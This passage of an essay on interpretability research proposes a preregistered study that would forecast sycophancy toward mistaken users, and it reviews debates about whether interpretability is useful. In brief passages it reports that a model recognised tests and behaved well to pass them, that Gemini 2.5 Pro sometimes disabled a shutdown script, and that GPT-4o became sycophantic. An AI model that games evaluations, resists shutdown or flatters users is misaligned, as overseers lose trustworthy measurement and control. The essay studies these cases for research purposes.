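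**Registration.** The team fits its forecasting methods to half of the 20 combinations, including how those models treat mistaken users. It then publishes its code and its forecasts for the other half before a second team tests them. If $p_i$ is the predicted share of mistaken users that model $i$ will agree with and $q_i$ the actual share, the error over $N$ models is

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-q_i)^2.$$

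Internal measurements might count as useful if they reduce $E$ by at least 20% compared with the best baseline. Researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling combinations rather than individual models, because models trained with the same settings tend to resemble each other.

**Behavioural baselines.** The simplest baseline makes predictions from the training settings alone, and another adds the model's confidence on familiar questions. Researchers can also ask the model which rule it follows, or test how it answers when the user gives no opinion. A model that has learned to agree with users might do badly on that test because it has no opinion to agree with. If the test predicts the result as well as the internal methods do, researchers don't need to examine the network's internals for this purpose. Each baseline should get as much data and tuning as the internal methods.

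**Interventions.** On questions where the user is wrong, researchers edit the model's internal representation of the user's belief so that it matches the correct answer. Models that agree with users should switch to the correct answer, while models that follow the truth should hardly change. In a further test, researchers use susceptibilities to choose extra training questions, as in Wang and Murfet's patterning experiments. The user is still right in all of these questions, but the theory should predict whether training on them favours agreeing with the user or following the truth. The team registers this prediction, then trains 100 new models to test it.

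The study would also need several controls:

- Two extra groups of models train on data in which users are sometimes wrong. One group learns to correct them and the other to agree. The internal measurements must be able to tell these groups apart.
- Researchers repeat the measurements on the original model and the interventions with random directions of the same size.
- They shuffle the results among models with the same training settings and refit the forecast. If it does as well as before, it has learned only the effect of the settings.
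- They check that each model can solve the sums without help, so that they don't mistake ignorance for agreement.

The team would also say in advance which results would count against each part of the hypothesis.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Internal measurements add information | They predict no better than the best baseline for new training settings |
| The measured variable affects the choice | Changing it has no more effect than changing a random direction |
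| Susceptibilities predict the effect of data | The extra questions don't move new models towards the predicted rule |
| The method works on larger models | The same procedure, fixed in advance, fails at the next size |

The first claim could hold while the second fails. In the bracket study, some attention heads predicted a rule that they did not implement. Such a signal could still be a useful warning, but we would have less reason to trust it in a different family of models. If all 400 models follow the same rule, the study can't test the first claim, so a small pilot should come first.

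Researchers would then repeat the study with models of about 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. The scaling rules from learning mechanics could help keep training comparable across sizes. Cost would limit the number of copies, which would make the results less precise. If a method correctly predicts the rule for 16 of 20 large models, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) says earlier work established susceptibilities in very small language models, so the part of the study that uses them may be the hardest to scale.

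### Why make this central to machine learning?

Benchmark scores are not enough to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. If a training method changes that behaviour, researchers comparing methods need to know about the change as well as the score.

Tests can also stop measuring what developers think they measure. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The measured rate fell unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This is one case, and the intervention only partly solved the problem, but the behavioural score alone was misleading.

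Neural networks are also unusually convenient to study. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and that experiments are easy to repeat. Unlike biologists, who can't rerun evolution, researchers can train a network hundreds of times with different random seeds.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives two examples of interpretability research leading to practical improvements in language models. He credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better versions of another language-model architecture. He also describes how studying closely the way transformers represent word order led to methods that helped them handle much longer texts. However, he defines interpretability broadly, including informal analysis that many engineers would regard as ordinary debugging.

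### Progress without explanations

Benchmarks and scaling have produced enormous progress without a science of this kind. Potts describes sceptics who think engineers should keep improving models instead of stopping to explain them. They often cite the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computation eventually beat systems built on human insight. Potts replies that some analysis helps simple methods scale, as the work on word order did.

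Potts accepts a stronger version of the objection for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing later training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody had to identify a circuit inside the model to do either. If Potts were responsible for judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

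A critic of Hobbhahn's agenda added that many academic fields already study why deep learning works and have not settled the question. The critic argued that extra researchers would therefore contribute little, and that their findings might make models more capable without making them safer. Another commenter replied that few people study trained models closely, because training works so well without it. Both could be right about different parts of the field, since developing a theory of why gradient descent succeeds is a very different project from registering a forecast of how a model will treat mistaken users.

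### Will the explanations arrive in time?

Simon and colleagues respond to impatience with slow progress by noting that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This offers little reassurance to anyone who expects very capable AI systems within a few years. Neel Nanda once hoped to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, he now thinks the most ambitious version of that hope probably won't be realised.

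Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already changed course, as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for making advanced AI go well, measures progress on concrete tasks and tries simple methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* draws a lesson from the team's research on sparse autoencoders. The researchers spent much of 2024 on these tools and improved how accurately they reconstructed activations, but struggled to tell what the improvement was worth. They learned more by testing whether probes built on the tools generalised better and, as described earlier, found that the probes mostly did not.

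In another project, the same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over its task, it always complied, so they didn't need more elaborate methods.

This change of direction still leaves room for the proposed study. The team accepts that a falsifiable prediction about a model can serve as a concrete task, and the study would provide one. The team also wants part of the field to continue more open-ended work. But it sets a higher standard for research on very small models, whose quirks may not carry over to current models. That is a good reason to keep the study's first stage short and move on to them within months.

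*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original aim on the grounds that developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working. The essay also reports that circuits have become smaller. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but they come from models trained to have few connections. The author also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that the tools can arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use, but Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability.

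### Large models may have no short explanation

A more basic worry is that networks may have no compact explanation. Sharkey and colleagues question whether networks can be reduced to short programs, and a commenter on the ambitious essay argues that models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a structure elsewhere in the network could invalidate the answer, as happens in practice with backup components. Each familiar kind of input might also have its own simple explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. If so, none of these explanations would help with unfamiliar inputs.

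A compact prediction doesn't require a compact account of the whole network. The scores that predicted the maze agents' choices, for example, explained almost nothing about how their networks worked. The study of mistaken users likewise involves predicting one number per model and measuring its error, so it could succeed even if most of the network remained unexplained.

However, forecasts of average behaviour are weak evidence about rare failures. If a model makes no serious error in 10,000 independent tests, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 errors in a million uses. Inputs chosen to cause errors could produce many more. Ruling out such errors would require something closer to the complete explanation that ambitious researchers want, at least for the parts of the network that could cause them.
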